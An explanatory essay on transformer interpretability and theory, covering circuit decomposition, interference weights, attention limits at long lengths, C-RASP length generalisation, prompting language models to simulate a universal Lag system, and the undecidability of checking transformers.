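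One of their case studies is also about closing brackets. After `< u , v`, the model predicts `>` with a probability of 0.547, and the adversarial method keeps 158 pieces. Attention in layers 1 and 2 carries information about the opening bracket to the last position, and pieces in the later feed-forward layers turn it into a prediction. Removing two of these feed-forward pieces from the full model lowers the probability to 0.046, and the model shifts to other closing symbols. This suggests that it still has the information that something is open, but not that it is an angle bracket. Removing the layer 2 attention pieces has a similar effect and lowers the probability to 0.02.

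Ordinary pruning is misleading here too. Removing the layer 1 attention pieces from the full model reduces the probability of `>` to 0.015, but removing them after switching off all pieces outside the 158 leaves the probability at almost 1.

In this analysis, the attention queries didn't seem to depend on the comma, which suggested that the model might also close the bracket directly after `u`. Its most probable next token there was `>`, although with a probability of only 0.119. Unlike the averaging circuit, the 158 pieces have no short description from which someone could derive what happens with a thousand tokens between the brackets.

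Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a piece in layer 2 that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but not to colons elsewhere. They left its v alone and replaced its u with the direction that raises the score of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit is good evidence about what the piece does, because they chose the new numbers from their understanding of it rather than by training. But they call the example cherry-picked, and a conventional small correction trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

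The decomposition is still rough. Using only the pieces labelled important, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8 to 12% of its training. A stronger adversary can also find harmful removals. After 20 steps of searching, the output differed from the original's by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means identical, and after 320 steps by 40. Complete resistance may not be the right goal, since an adversary can combine many tiny, meaningless effects into a large one. The researchers don't know how much resistance is enough.

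### Large weights that don't help

Even when the units are understandable, the weights between them can be misleading. A position's vector has far fewer numbers than there are features to represent, so the features' directions have to overlap. In a vector of two numbers, for example, only two directions can be at right angles. If three features share it at angles of 120°, writing 1 for one feature also writes −0.5 for each of the others. Training can make these side effects small or rare but can't remove them all. Connections that exist only because of this overlap are called interference weights.

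Turner and colleagues at Anthropic looked for them in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and vectors of 256 numbers. They multiplied its matrices together to get the direct effect of every unit on every other, including each input token's effect on each output token. This gave about 331 million "virtual" weights.

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the token "E" follows "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Other parts of the network almost always outweigh it, so someone who read the weights from largest to smallest would wrongly conclude that the model has learned to write "INutions".

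Turner and colleagues used two measurements to separate useful weights from interference. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the output, and helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful. In the middle range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so the researchers couldn't use effectiveness to separate them.

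There are still too many weights left to read. In a random sample, almost half of the weights were helpful on average, which would mean over 100 million helpful weights in a model with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights. They suspect that ranking these weights better wouldn't help much and that progress requires different units, such as groups of tokens that behave alike.

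Both measurements also require running the model. The estimates of effectiveness used about 537 million tokens of training text, so they apply to text of that kind. The weight from "IN" to "utions" does little harm because the rest of the network makes "utions" implausible in the contexts where "IN" normally appears. On very different text, a weight that had looked ineffective could start to matter, so a cleaned-up set of weights may not reliably predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

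### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many individual weights have a simple description. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". They then tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied.

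Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.002, which recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply brings the loss down to 2.009, which recovers 10%. This rule would pass, because the first figure has to be at least 75% and the second at most 25%. The rule also has to exclude at least half of all positions, since otherwise a rule that applied everywhere would always pass.

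The researchers sampled nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers of four models. These included Gao and colleagues' Python model, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. They checked each rule on new text, first on one sample and then more strictly on ten:

| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
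|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives the figures from the easier check, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The stricter check lowers all the rates but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models, because much of the dense models' apparent success depended on which sample the researchers used. The absolute rates changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same, so the ranking is more certain than the rates.

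A rule of this kind describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes. The rules also mostly concern the current token and its immediate neighbours, and none of them tracked a state such as "inside an open string". A weight that matters only inside nested lists would therefore probably count as uninterpretable, even if its function is simple. Even a complete collection of these rules would not have revealed that the Python model averages over its context, because the averaging comes from how an attention head combines many positions.

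### Explanations of a single token

Sharkey and colleagues observe that most work on mechanisms predicts a single step, and this is true of these circuits too. All 20 of Gao and colleagues' tasks end with the choice of one token, and each set of pieces in Bushnaq and colleagues' case studies accounts for one prediction after one prompt. Even a small change to the prompt leads to a different set. The method keeps 160 pieces for "The prince lost", but only 95 of them in the same positions for "The princess lost".

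A model that writes a whole program makes hundreds of such choices, and each depends on the ones before it. If a circuit predicts each token correctly with 99% probability and its errors are independent, it predicts 100 tokens in a row correctly only 37% of the time. After the first error, its predictions also apply to a text that the model didn't write.

The bracket circuit's explanation of a single token can help us predict part of a longer output. Suppose the model is itself writing a nested list with two open brackets, and the threshold is again 0.15. The average falls from 0.154 after 13 tokens to 0.143 after 14, so we can predict that from then on the model will use one closing bracket where it needs two. But we can't predict from the circuit when the model will end the list, or whether it will add the missing bracket in the next step. If the model doesn't add it, the faulty line becomes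 part of the context for all the code that follows, and other circuits determine how the model responds to it.

Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single predictions into accounts of broader behaviours and eventually of the whole model. They aren't sure their decomposition is robust enough for this. Even a complete account of how a model picks its next token would give only the rule for one step, as Rule 110's table does.

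## What can be proved about a transformer at every input length

The bracket circuit makes errors on long lists because its attention head gives every token the same score. Even a head with very unequal scores spreads its attention thinly when the input is long enough. This follows from a limit on the scores and the definition of softmax, so we can prove it without knowing what the head does.

### A limit on attention to one token

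Suppose a head's scores lie between −B and B in every text. A token gets the most attention if its own score is B and the other n − 1 tokens all have −B. Its share is then

```
e^B / (e^B + (n − 1)·e^(−B))  =  e^(2B) / (n − 1 + e^(2B))
```

With B = 5, e^(2B) is about 22,026, which gives these limits:

| Tokens in the text | Largest possible share for one token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |
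| 22,027 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 |

The limit holds at every length, including untested ones, provided that the same B applies to all texts, ordinary softmax runs over the whole context, and the model doesn't rescale its scores as the text grows.

If the vocabulary is finite, fixed weights guarantee that some such B exists, as Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved. A finite vocabulary supplies finitely many input vectors. Feed-forward layers are continuous, so they turn a limited range of vectors into another limited range. Attention outputs averages, and an average never lies outside the range of the values that go into it. After any fixed number of layers, the vectors and the scores therefore stay within limits that don't depend on the length of the text. (If the model adds position vectors,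 these have to stay within a fixed range too.)

The limit applies to single tokens, so a thousand tokens with high scores can still share nearly all the attention, and later layers can amplify a share of 2%. The problem is greatest for functions whose output depends on a constant number of inputs, however many there are, which Veličković and colleagues call sharp. Taking the maximum of a list is sharp in this sense, while taking the average isn't, because it depends on every item.

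### How soon attention spreads out

The length at which a head loses its focus depends on the spread of its scores, the difference between the highest and the lowest. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread in Gemma 2B and 7B, two small language models from Google, on about 4,000 tokens of code. In the 2B model it ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads and averaged 5.69. In a text of that length, a head with the average spread can give one token at most 7% of its attention. The head with the widest spread could give one token over 99%, and its limit would not fall below half until the text reached about 2.6 million tokens. One head in the 7B model had a spread of 32.74, so its limit would stay above half beyond 100 trillion tokens, and the theorem, though true, has no practical importance for it. These spreads come from a single text, so they are not the B that holds for all texts.

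In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and output a feature of it. Training used sets of up to 16 items. Accuracy on larger sets, averaged over ten training runs, fell steadily:

| Items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |

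Spread-out attention is probably not the only cause. Larger sets also contain more items close to the maximum, so the wrong item is more likely to get the highest score. The researchers sharpened the softmax whenever attention was too spread out, without changing the model's weights. This raised accuracy only from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384.

### Architectures that escape the limit

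One way to escape the limit is to multiply all scores by the logarithm of n. If the important token's original score is g higher than everyone else's, its share becomes

```
n^g / (n^g + n − 1)
```

At 1,000 tokens, the share is 0.999 for g = 2, 0.5 for g = 1 and 0.03 for g = 0.5. As n grows, it approaches 1 if g is above 1 and 0 if g is below 1. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) used a remedy of this kind for tasks that require attention to a single position. It also helped a translation model with longer texts.

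A model can also restrict each head to a window of nearby tokens, so that n stops growing, or give all the attention to the token with the highest score. Other designs remove unneeded tokens from the context or drop the requirement that the attention shares add up to 1. Veličković and colleagues recommend research on such designs but note their drawbacks. For example, models that attend only to the highest-scoring token are hard to train at large scale, and models whose shares don't have to add up to 1 have more difficulty ranking tokens.

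### One changed symbol in a long input

If no token can get much attention in a long text, changing one token shouldn't affect the output much. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved this by comparing two inputs of length n that differ in one token before the last position. The vectors at the changed position may differ a lot. Other positions receive the difference only through attention, and the changed position gets at most a constant divided by n of their attention. In the next layer, each of these positions averages one large difference with many differences of order 1/n, and the result is again of order 1/n. The constant grows from layer to layer, but the number of layers is the same at every length, so the final vector at the last position changes by at most a constant divided by n.

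Hahn's main example is parity, which is whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s. Flipping any one bit reverses the answer at every length, but it changes the transformer's final vector less and less as the string grows. Hahn asks the transformer to predict the next symbol of a string that can end only after an even number of 1s. As the strings get longer, the transformer gives nearly the same probabilities after even and odd counts, and its average loss approaches that of a model that ignores the earlier bits. A recurrent network can solve the task at every length by storing one bit and flipping it whenever it reads a 1.

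This limits the transformer's confidence rather than its accuracy, because a difference of order 1/n can still have the right sign. Chiang and Cholak built a transformer by hand that recognises parity with perfect accuracy. They also used layer normalisation, which rescales vectors inside the network, to bring its loss as close to zero as they liked. On a real computer, which stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, rounding would eventually erase a difference that shrinks as the input grows.

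For transformers that attend only to the highest-scoring token, Hahn also proved a limit on accuracy. Fixing a small fraction of the input symbols can capture so much of the attention that the output depends on only a constant number of the remaining symbols. In a long enough string, some bits therefore affect the parity but not the transformer's output.

Both results apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and the constants can be very large. Hahn points out that for any maximum length, it is possible to construct a transformer that computes parity correctly up to that length. A model with enough layers and heads may therefore not be affected by these limits on sentences of ordinary length.

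### What an ideal learner would find

All these results concern given weights, whether trained or designed by hand. They don't show which weights training will produce. For instance, some weights solve parity, but transformers trained on parity have repeatedly failed on strings longer than those in training.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies length generalisation, which means getting longer inputs right after training on shorter ones. It replaces real training with an idealised learner. For a context window of n tokens, the learner sees the correct output for every input of up to n/2 tokens. It then chooses a transformer that reproduces all these outputs and is as simple as possible, or very nearly. The measure of complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the precision and size of the weights,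 and a penalty for attention that depends only on token positions.

They proved that this learner eventually succeeds if a single "limit transformer" can solve the task at all lengths. A limit transformer is a mathematical device that nobody trains. It has an unlimited context window and a fixed number of digits for its weights. Its position vectors must repeat with a fixed period, and any other effect of position must depend only on the distance between two tokens and vanish beyond a fixed distance.

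Because of these restrictions, only finitely many algorithms are as simple as the correct one. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some finite input length. Once training inputs are long enough to expose all those mistakes, the learner can choose only algorithms that are right at every length. The proof therefore guarantees that the learner eventually succeeds, but it doesn't give the training length required.

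### Programs that count

To find out which tasks qualify, Huang and colleagues used C-RASP, a small programming language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024. A C-RASP program can check which token is at a position, count the earlier positions that meet a condition, and add, subtract or compare counts. Huang and colleagues added the two permitted uses of position and proved that a limit transformer can carry out every program in the extended language. Two examples are:

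```
more a's than b's:        count(a) > count(b)

brackets nested at most   at every position:  0 ≤ count(open) − count(close) ≤ 4
four deep:                at the end:         count(open) = count(close)
```

Attention is well suited to counting because a head that gives every token the same score outputs a count divided by the text length n. If one head outputs count(a)/n and another count(b)/n, the larger count gives the larger output at every length. To compare a count with a constant such as 4, the network needs a threshold that shrinks as the text grows. A start marker that occurs once can provide this, since its average is 1/n. The bracket circuit used a fixed threshold instead.

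| Task | Predicted to work on longer inputs? |
|---|---|
| Are there more a's than b's? | yes |
| Are brackets of one type correctly matched? | yes |
| Does a row of a's have an even length? | yes, with periodic position vectors |
| Is the number of 1s even (parity)? | no |
| Copy a string without repeated tokens | yes |
| Copy any string | no |
| Add two n-digit numbers | no |
| Ignoring all e's, is the last symbol a b? | no |

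The two questions about even numbers show how specific the predictions are. A row of a's has an even length if its last position is even, and a position vector with period 2 encodes this. In a string of bits, however, the last position doesn't determine how many of the bits are 1s.

The last row is a simple version of FlipFlop, a memory task in which the model must recall the most recent relevant symbol. Transformers learn it almost perfectly but keep making occasional errors, which *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) attributes to the lack of a C-RASP program for the task.

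### Copying with and without repeated tokens

A transformer can copy a string with no repeated tokens by looking up the last token it wrote. For example, if it is copying C A D B and has written C A so far, it finds A in the original and writes the token that follows, D. This takes two layers. In the first, each position records the token before it. In the second, the current token attends to the position whose recorded token matches it. The same lookup works wherever the tokens are in the string.

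With A B A C, the lookup fails after an A, because B follows A in one place and C in another. Matching the last two tokens instead of one would resolve this case, but longer strings can repeat pairs too, and no fixed number of tokens is enough for all strings.

Huang and colleagues also proved that no limit transformer with the required restrictions can copy arbitrary strings by any other method. If an input of 2N tokens is cut in half, all the information the transformer can use from the first half when processing the second fits into C·log N bits, where C depends on the transformer but not on N. Copying a random string of N bits requires all N. If C were 20, the transformer could pass on about 133 bits from a string of 100, which might be enough, but only about 200 bits from a string of 1,000. So a transformer that copies short strings perfectly must still fail on long enough ones.

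A string without repeats over a vocabulary of 100 tokens can be at most 100 tokens long, so copying such strings at "every length" has little meaning unless the vocabulary also grows. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, and learning models in which the vocabulary can grow with the length.

### Trained to length 50, tested to length 150

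Huang and colleagues then checked the predictions on transformers trained in the ordinary way. They trained the models on inputs of length up to 50 and tested generalisation on lengths 101 to 150. They had chosen each model's settings by its performance up to length 100, so lengths 51 to 100 were not an independent test. An answer counted as correct only if the model got every step right.

On eight algorithmic tasks, the outcomes matched the predictions. Models trained to copy strings without repeats also copied longer ones, while models trained to copy strings with repeats did badly on longer ones. The researchers also tested 17 formal languages, each a set of strings defined by a simple pattern. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four, and models generalised only on the 13. Earlier measures of a language's complexity predicted these outcomes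 much less well.

This is strong evidence for a theory that assumes such an unrealistic learner, but it covers only lengths up to three times those in training. It also doesn't prove that a model that passes at length 150 has learned the C-RASP program. A program that compares opening with closing brackets would solve the nested-list task at every length, yet the OpenAI model learned to judge by density.

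The prediction of failure has weaker support than the prediction of success. The main theorem doesn't exclude generalisation from n/2 to n on tasks without a program, and one result for addition may be an example. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Nogueira and colleagues (2021) in which models with up to 3 billion parameters couldn't add 20-digit numbers after training on 15 digits, but models trained on 30 digits generalised to 60.

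### How long the training examples must be

A guarantee is more useful if someone can calculate the length at which training may stop. For one-layer transformers this is possible. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, did so by replacing a long input with a short one that has nearly the same effect. If a model's output depends only on the proportion of a's, for example, it treats a string of a million tokens with 30% a's like a string of ten tokens with three. Two models that agree on all short strings must then also agree, approximately, on all long ones. Leaving out a constant factor, their sufficient training length is the larger of

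```
2^(p/γ)    and    L² · Δ⁷ · V⁶ · τ² / ε²
```

where p is the number of bits of precision, γ the smallest gap between different attention scores, L a measure of the size of the weights, Δ the period of the position vectors, V the size of the vocabulary, τ the distance over which position matters and ε the permitted error. Halving the permitted error multiplies the second expression by 4, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 64. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens alone contributes a factor of about 10²⁸, so the formula gives no practical advice for language models. But it is an upper limit, and much shorter inputs may be enough.

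In Izzo and colleagues' experiments with small one- and two-layer transformers, the error rose with input length and then levelled off. Training on longer inputs lowered that level, and larger periods or vocabularies raised it, as their theory predicts.

For C-RASP programs that nest one count inside another, which corresponds to two layers of attention, Yang and colleagues proved that no general formula of this kind can exist. Suppose there were a computable length N such that any two different programs of a given size disagree on some string of at most N tokens. One could then decide whether a program accepts any string at all, by comparing it with a program that rejects everything on all strings up to N. But C-RASP programs can express equations in whole numbers, with the number of times a letter occurs as the value of an unknown. Addition is easy, since a program can require count(x)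 + count(y) = count(z). For multiplication, the program accepts strings such as

```
xx  zzyZZY  zzyZZY  zzyZZY
```

This has two x's, three y's and 2 · 3 = 6 z's. The capital letters help keep all blocks the same size. At each y, count(z) − count(Z) must equal count(x), and at each Y, count(z) must equal count(Z). A program for a system of equations accepts some string exactly if the equations have a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide for all such equations whether a solution exists, so a computable N is impossible too.

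A sufficient length exists for each program size, so the result doesn't mean that any particular task requires endless training. But no algorithm can calculate a safe length for all sizes, because the necessary length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size.

| Type of program or transformer | Training length sufficient for all inputs |
|---|---|
| C-RASP with one layer of counting | polynomial in the largest constant |
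| Restricted two-layer C-RASP | exponential in the largest constant |
| General C-RASP, two or more layers | exists, but no computable limit |
| Transformers that also round inside attention | exponential in the size of the transformer |

The limits for C-RASP with one layer and for restricted two-layer programs come from Chen, Ma and Li (2025), whose results Yang and colleagues summarise. The restricted programs can't compare a difference of counts with a constant, so they can't express the limit of four nested brackets described above.

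Transformers on real hardware round their numbers inside attention, so they belong in the last row. With a fixed number of digits, a head can't spread its attention evenly over an unlimited number of positions, because very small shares round to zero. Such transformers can count only up to a threshold, which makes the required length computable, though it can still be enormous. Yang and colleagues give the example of a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision that accepts a string only if it contains at least 2ᵖ a's. With 16 bits, that is 65,536 a's, and on all shorter strings the transformer behaves exactly like one that rejects everything.

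### How many examples it takes

The number of strings matters as well as their length. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, so a learner can't see them all. Zetzsche and colleagues reduced the known requirement.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) relies on the fact that some long strings, such as a million a's, have very short descriptions. It proves that, for one-layer C-RASP and for programs that count only up to a threshold, the learner needs only strings with short descriptions. The number of examples that suffices is then exponential in the size of the program, whereas the earlier bound was doubly exponential.

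They used this to explain an apparent counterexample to the C-RASP theory. If a string may contain at most 2k ones, a program can solve parity by listing the even counts from 0 to 2k. The theory therefore predicts success on longer strings, but trained transformers fail even at moderate values of k, such as 50. The list makes the program's size grow with k, so the sufficient number of examples grows exponentially with k. Checking for more than k ones takes a single comparison, whose size grows in proportion to the number of digits in k, and transformers generalise almost perfectly on that task. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Zetzsche and colleagues have only an upper limit for parity, which doesn't prove that exponentially many examples are needed.

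*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) derives limits on generalization for fixed-precision transformers with many layers, and finds that a few long strings can also work better than many short ones for the same amount of training.

Ordinary training uses only a sample of strings and may not find the simplest solution that fits them. Yang and colleagues note that even in controlled experiments, transformers generalise to longer strings only to a limited extent, for instance from length 50 to 150 or from 40 to 500, and perform worse when the strings are long enough.

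Someone who has the trained weights can examine that one transformer and ignore what training tends to find. But the equations above are an obstacle here too, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary transformer that doesn't round inside attention accepts at least one string. An algorithm can decide this for programs that count only up to a threshold, but Zetzsche and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

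## A language model made to run a universal computer

Nothing in a transformer's weights limits how many tokens it can generate. In 2024, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini used this to make a commercial language model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, act as a universal computer. They wrote one long prompt and checked 2,027 short answers, without changing or inspecting the model's weights.

### Reading at the front, writing at the end

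The model simulates a Lag system, a type of machine that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. At each step, a Lag system reads the first few symbols of a string, appends to the end whatever its rules prescribe for those symbols, and deletes the first one. The cyclic tag systems in Cook's proof for Rule 110 also delete at the front and append at the end.

Take strings of letters in which one letter has a mark (\*), and three rules that each read two letters:

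- If neither letter has the mark, append the first letter.
- If the second letter has the mark, append the first letter with a mark.
- If the first letter has the mark, append it without the mark.

```
a  b  c* d      reads a b     appends a
b  c* d  a      reads b c*    appends b*
c* d  a  b*     reads c* d    appends c
d  a  b* c      reads d a     appends d
a  b* c  d
```

After four steps the letters are back in order, and the mark has moved from c to b. Each letter's new state depends on its previous state and that of its right-hand neighbour, as in a cellular automaton on a ring that updates one cell at a time.

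### From a moving mark to a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a head that reads and writes a tape. The head is in one of a few states and moves one place left or right at each step. In the Lag system, the string holds the tape's contents, and a mark shows the head's position and state.

Moving the head left takes two trips through the string, or 2n steps for n symbols. Moving it right takes more steps because a symbol can react only to its right-hand neighbour. Information therefore travels only leftwards, and a signal has to go almost all the way round the ring to arrive one place to the right. The signal also has to stop there. The old position can detect its arrival, but the reply must travel leftwards too, and by then a circling signal would have moved on. Schuurmans and colleagues therefore added a slow signal that moves one place for each circuit of the fast one and is still in place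 when the reply arrives. The complete move right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps, which is 840 for a string of 10 symbols and 980,400 for a string of 100.

When the head runs into the end of the tape, a rule appends two symbols, a blank and a new end marker, instead of one. The string can't grow in any other way.

The researchers translated a universal Turing machine by Neary and Woods, with 15 states and two tape symbols, into a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. Sixteen of the rules append two symbols.

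### One prompt and 2,027 checks

Each of the 262 symbols had a two-token name. Every call to Gemini contained the same prompt, which listed all the rules, followed by the first two symbols of the string. Gemini answered with one or two symbols, which a simple outside program appended to the string before moving forward one symbol. The researchers used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and fixed all random seeds.

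After some experimenting, they found a prompt with which Gemini gave the right answer for all 2,027 pairs. This finite test supports a claim about runs of any length, because the model receives only the prompt and two symbols at each step, however long the string becomes. The test therefore covers every input the model can receive during a run, and if each step is right, the whole run is right. The thinning of attention on long inputs doesn't matter here, because the context never gets longer.

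The argument requires the model to give the same answer every time a given pair comes up. If it made one random mistake in a million answers, it would have only about a 38% chance of completing a single move to the right in a string of 100 symbols.

### Knowing every step but not the outcome

Knowing the 2,027 answers, like knowing the eight entries of Rule 110's table, does not give someone a general way to predict what the system will eventually do. The universal machine stops when its head reads a 1 in state J, so the run ends if the symbol for this situation appears. No algorithm can tell for every starting string whether that symbol will appear.

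Reading Gemini's weights wouldn't change this. For this prompt, even a perfect account of the weights could give only the answers to the 2,027 pairs, which the researchers already had. By contrast, the 432-parameter network and the bracket circuit were hard to predict because people lacked a complete and accurate description of what the network computes.

The result applies to all starting strings taken together, and it leaves many narrower questions open to an answer:

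- Particular strings can be easy. Under the three toy rules above, the string a b c\* d returns to its starting state after 12 steps, which settles its entire future.
- A time limit makes any single run easy to settle. Asking whether *any* input makes a machine stop in time is harder. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) lists the standard results for Turing machines: the question is NP-complete if the time limit is written out as a row of marks, and undecidable if there is no limit.
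- Restricted classes of machine can be decidable. Without the 16 rules that append two symbols, the Lag system's string never grows, so every run either stops or repeats itself, as on a finite grid.

A proof about one machine and one input may also exist even though no general method would find it. For example, mathematicians can prove that particular programs never stop, although the halting problem is undecidable in general.

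### Universality without training

Google has since withdrawn the Gemini 1.5 models, so nobody can repeat the test on them. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) therefore repeated it on Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download. Their Lag system is slightly smaller, with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. An automated search found the prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback. With the final prompt, the model followed all 1,857 rules.

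The researchers then tried networks with random weights. An untrained network can't follow written instructions, so instead of using a prompt, they trained a codebook that represents each Lag symbol as a list of numbers and left the network frozen. They tested attention networks, recurrent networks and a less common design that adjusts some of its own weights as it reads, with 30 random starting points. With lists of 64 numbers, every run produced a codebook that let the random network carry out all 1,857 rules.

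The codebook can't implement the rules alone, because it encodes each symbol separately and the rules depend on pairs of symbols. But it contains about 16,000 numbers, 64 for each of about 250 symbols, and training can adjust them until the random network's responses to 1,857 pairs match the table. The result is still valid, but it is less surprising given how many numbers training can adjust.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes language models easier to direct, a property they call programmability, but isn't the source of their computational power. They also argue that a model's failures at planning or arithmetic can't come from an inherent limit on what it can compute, since a suitable prompt must exist, but this holds only in a weak sense. Universality guarantees that some encoding of the task, run through the Lag system for perhaps an enormous number of steps, produces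 the answer in encoded form, but it doesn't guarantee a prompt of reasonable length that works in an ordinary conversation.

The experiment with random weights also limits what we can learn about a particular model from its universality. If trained and untrained networks are both universal, knowing that a model is universal does not help predict how it will respond to an ordinary question.

### A window without outside memory

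An unlimited run needs unlimited memory, and in these experiments the memory is the string kept by the outside program. Consider a model without one. It uses greedy decoding, has a window of 1,000 tokens and drops the oldest token whenever the window is full. The next window then depends only on the current one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible full windows is

```
100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000
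```

This is a finite machine, so in principle an algorithm can decide any question about its long-run behaviour. In practice, no computer could check more than a vanishingly small fraction of 10^5,000 windows.

The model's finite window can still help with prediction. If all 1,000 tokens in the window exactly match an earlier window, an observer can predict the rest of the run with certainty. A repeated sentence isn't enough, because earlier tokens in the window may still differ.

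### The program around the model

Deployed models usually have something outside the window. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, that this part determines a system's computational power more than the transformer does. They describe a fixed system as a triple (T, D, C). T is the transformer, with fixed weights, a fixed window and a fixed number of digits for its calculations. D is the rule that selects a token from the transformer's probabilities. C is the context manager, which stores text and controls what goes into the window at each step.

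Many earlier proofs that transformers are universal apply to a family of growing models. They assume that the context window or numerical precision increases with the length of the input or the run, so some transformer works for each length but no single one works for all lengths. Cui and colleagues compare this to electronic circuits. A circuit that adds 8-bit numbers can't add 16-bit ones, and a separate circuit for each size doesn't amount to a single universal computer. Results about growing families are still useful because they show how much window or precision a task requires.

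For fixed systems, the power depends on C:

| What the context manager does | Power of the system |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary when the window is full | at most a machine with constant memory |
| Deletes the first token and appends one at the end | a machine with memory proportional to the input |
| Deletes the first token and appends one or two | universal |
| Lets the model read and write an outside memory | universal |
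| Lets the model run programs | universal, whatever the transformer does |

Summarising is the weakest because everything the system retains from earlier text must fit in the window. Suppose it has to read a string of bits and then check whether a second string is identical. If the window has 10^5,000 possible contents, then for strings longer than about 16,600 bits there are more possible strings than contents. At least two different strings must therefore leave the system in the same state, and it will treat them alike from then on. Neither a better summary prompt nor better weights can fix this if the window stays the same.

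The second and third rows differ only in whether the string can grow, which in the Gemini experiment depended on 16 of the 2,027 rules. Lewandowski and colleagues count the growing string as part of decoding and call universality intrinsic to decoding, while Cui and colleagues agree on the facts but count the string as part of the context manager. Cui and colleagues' description is more helpful for prediction because it shows what an observer has to know besides the weights. Two products with the same model can have different long-run behaviour if one summarises its history and the other saves it to files.

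Programming assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI offer summarising commands, but language models with tools can often also run programs. The tool alone makes the system in the last row of the table universal, so that system's universality is no evidence about the transformer. Cui and colleagues add that universality doesn't show whether a model can learn a given procedure or use it reliably.

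### Checking a transformer on every input

Undecidable questions can arise even when a transformer reads its input once and gives a single answer, as the C-RASP programs for equations show. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether an algorithm can determine if a given transformer accepts any input at all. Many practical checks have this form. Verifying that a model accepts only files in which every key has a value means looking for an accepted file with a missing value. Verifying that certain words together always trigger a spam filter means looking for a message that contains them all and gets through.

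Sälzer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always answer this question if inputs may be of any length and the transformer computes with enough precision. Their proof uses tiles with rules about which tile may be next to or below which. The tiles form a triangle, and the input lists them row by row:

```
row 0:   1
row 1:   2  3
row 2:   4  5  6
```

The tile below position 2 is at position 4, and the one below position 3 is at position 5. In general, the tile below one in row i comes i + 1 places later in the list. Attention heads can look up these places, so a transformer with four layers can check all neighbouring pairs and accept only if every pair is allowed. A triangle of tiles can also record a computation, with one row per step. The transformer then checks a finished record of the computation instead of carrying it out, and deciding whether it accepts at least one input is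 equivalent to deciding whether the computation ever stops.

The result changes with the assumptions:

| Inputs and precision | Can an algorithm always decide whether the transformer accepts some input? |
|---|---|
| Any length, precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | no |
| Up to a given length | yes, but the problem is NP-complete or harder |
| Any length, fixed number of bits | yes, but exponential time can be necessary |

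A transformer with a fixed number of bits can distinguish only a limited number of situations. A very long accepted input must therefore contain removable stretches that don't affect the answer. So if the transformer accepts any input, it accepts one below a calculable length, and an algorithm can try all inputs up to that length. That length can be exponential in the size of the transformer.

Real models compute with a fixed number of bits, so the undecidability result doesn't strictly apply to them, but the result about the amount of computation required does. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies a simple type of transformer in which each head attends to a single position. It shows that checking whether two of these transformers always give the same answer is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory required can grow exponentially with their size.

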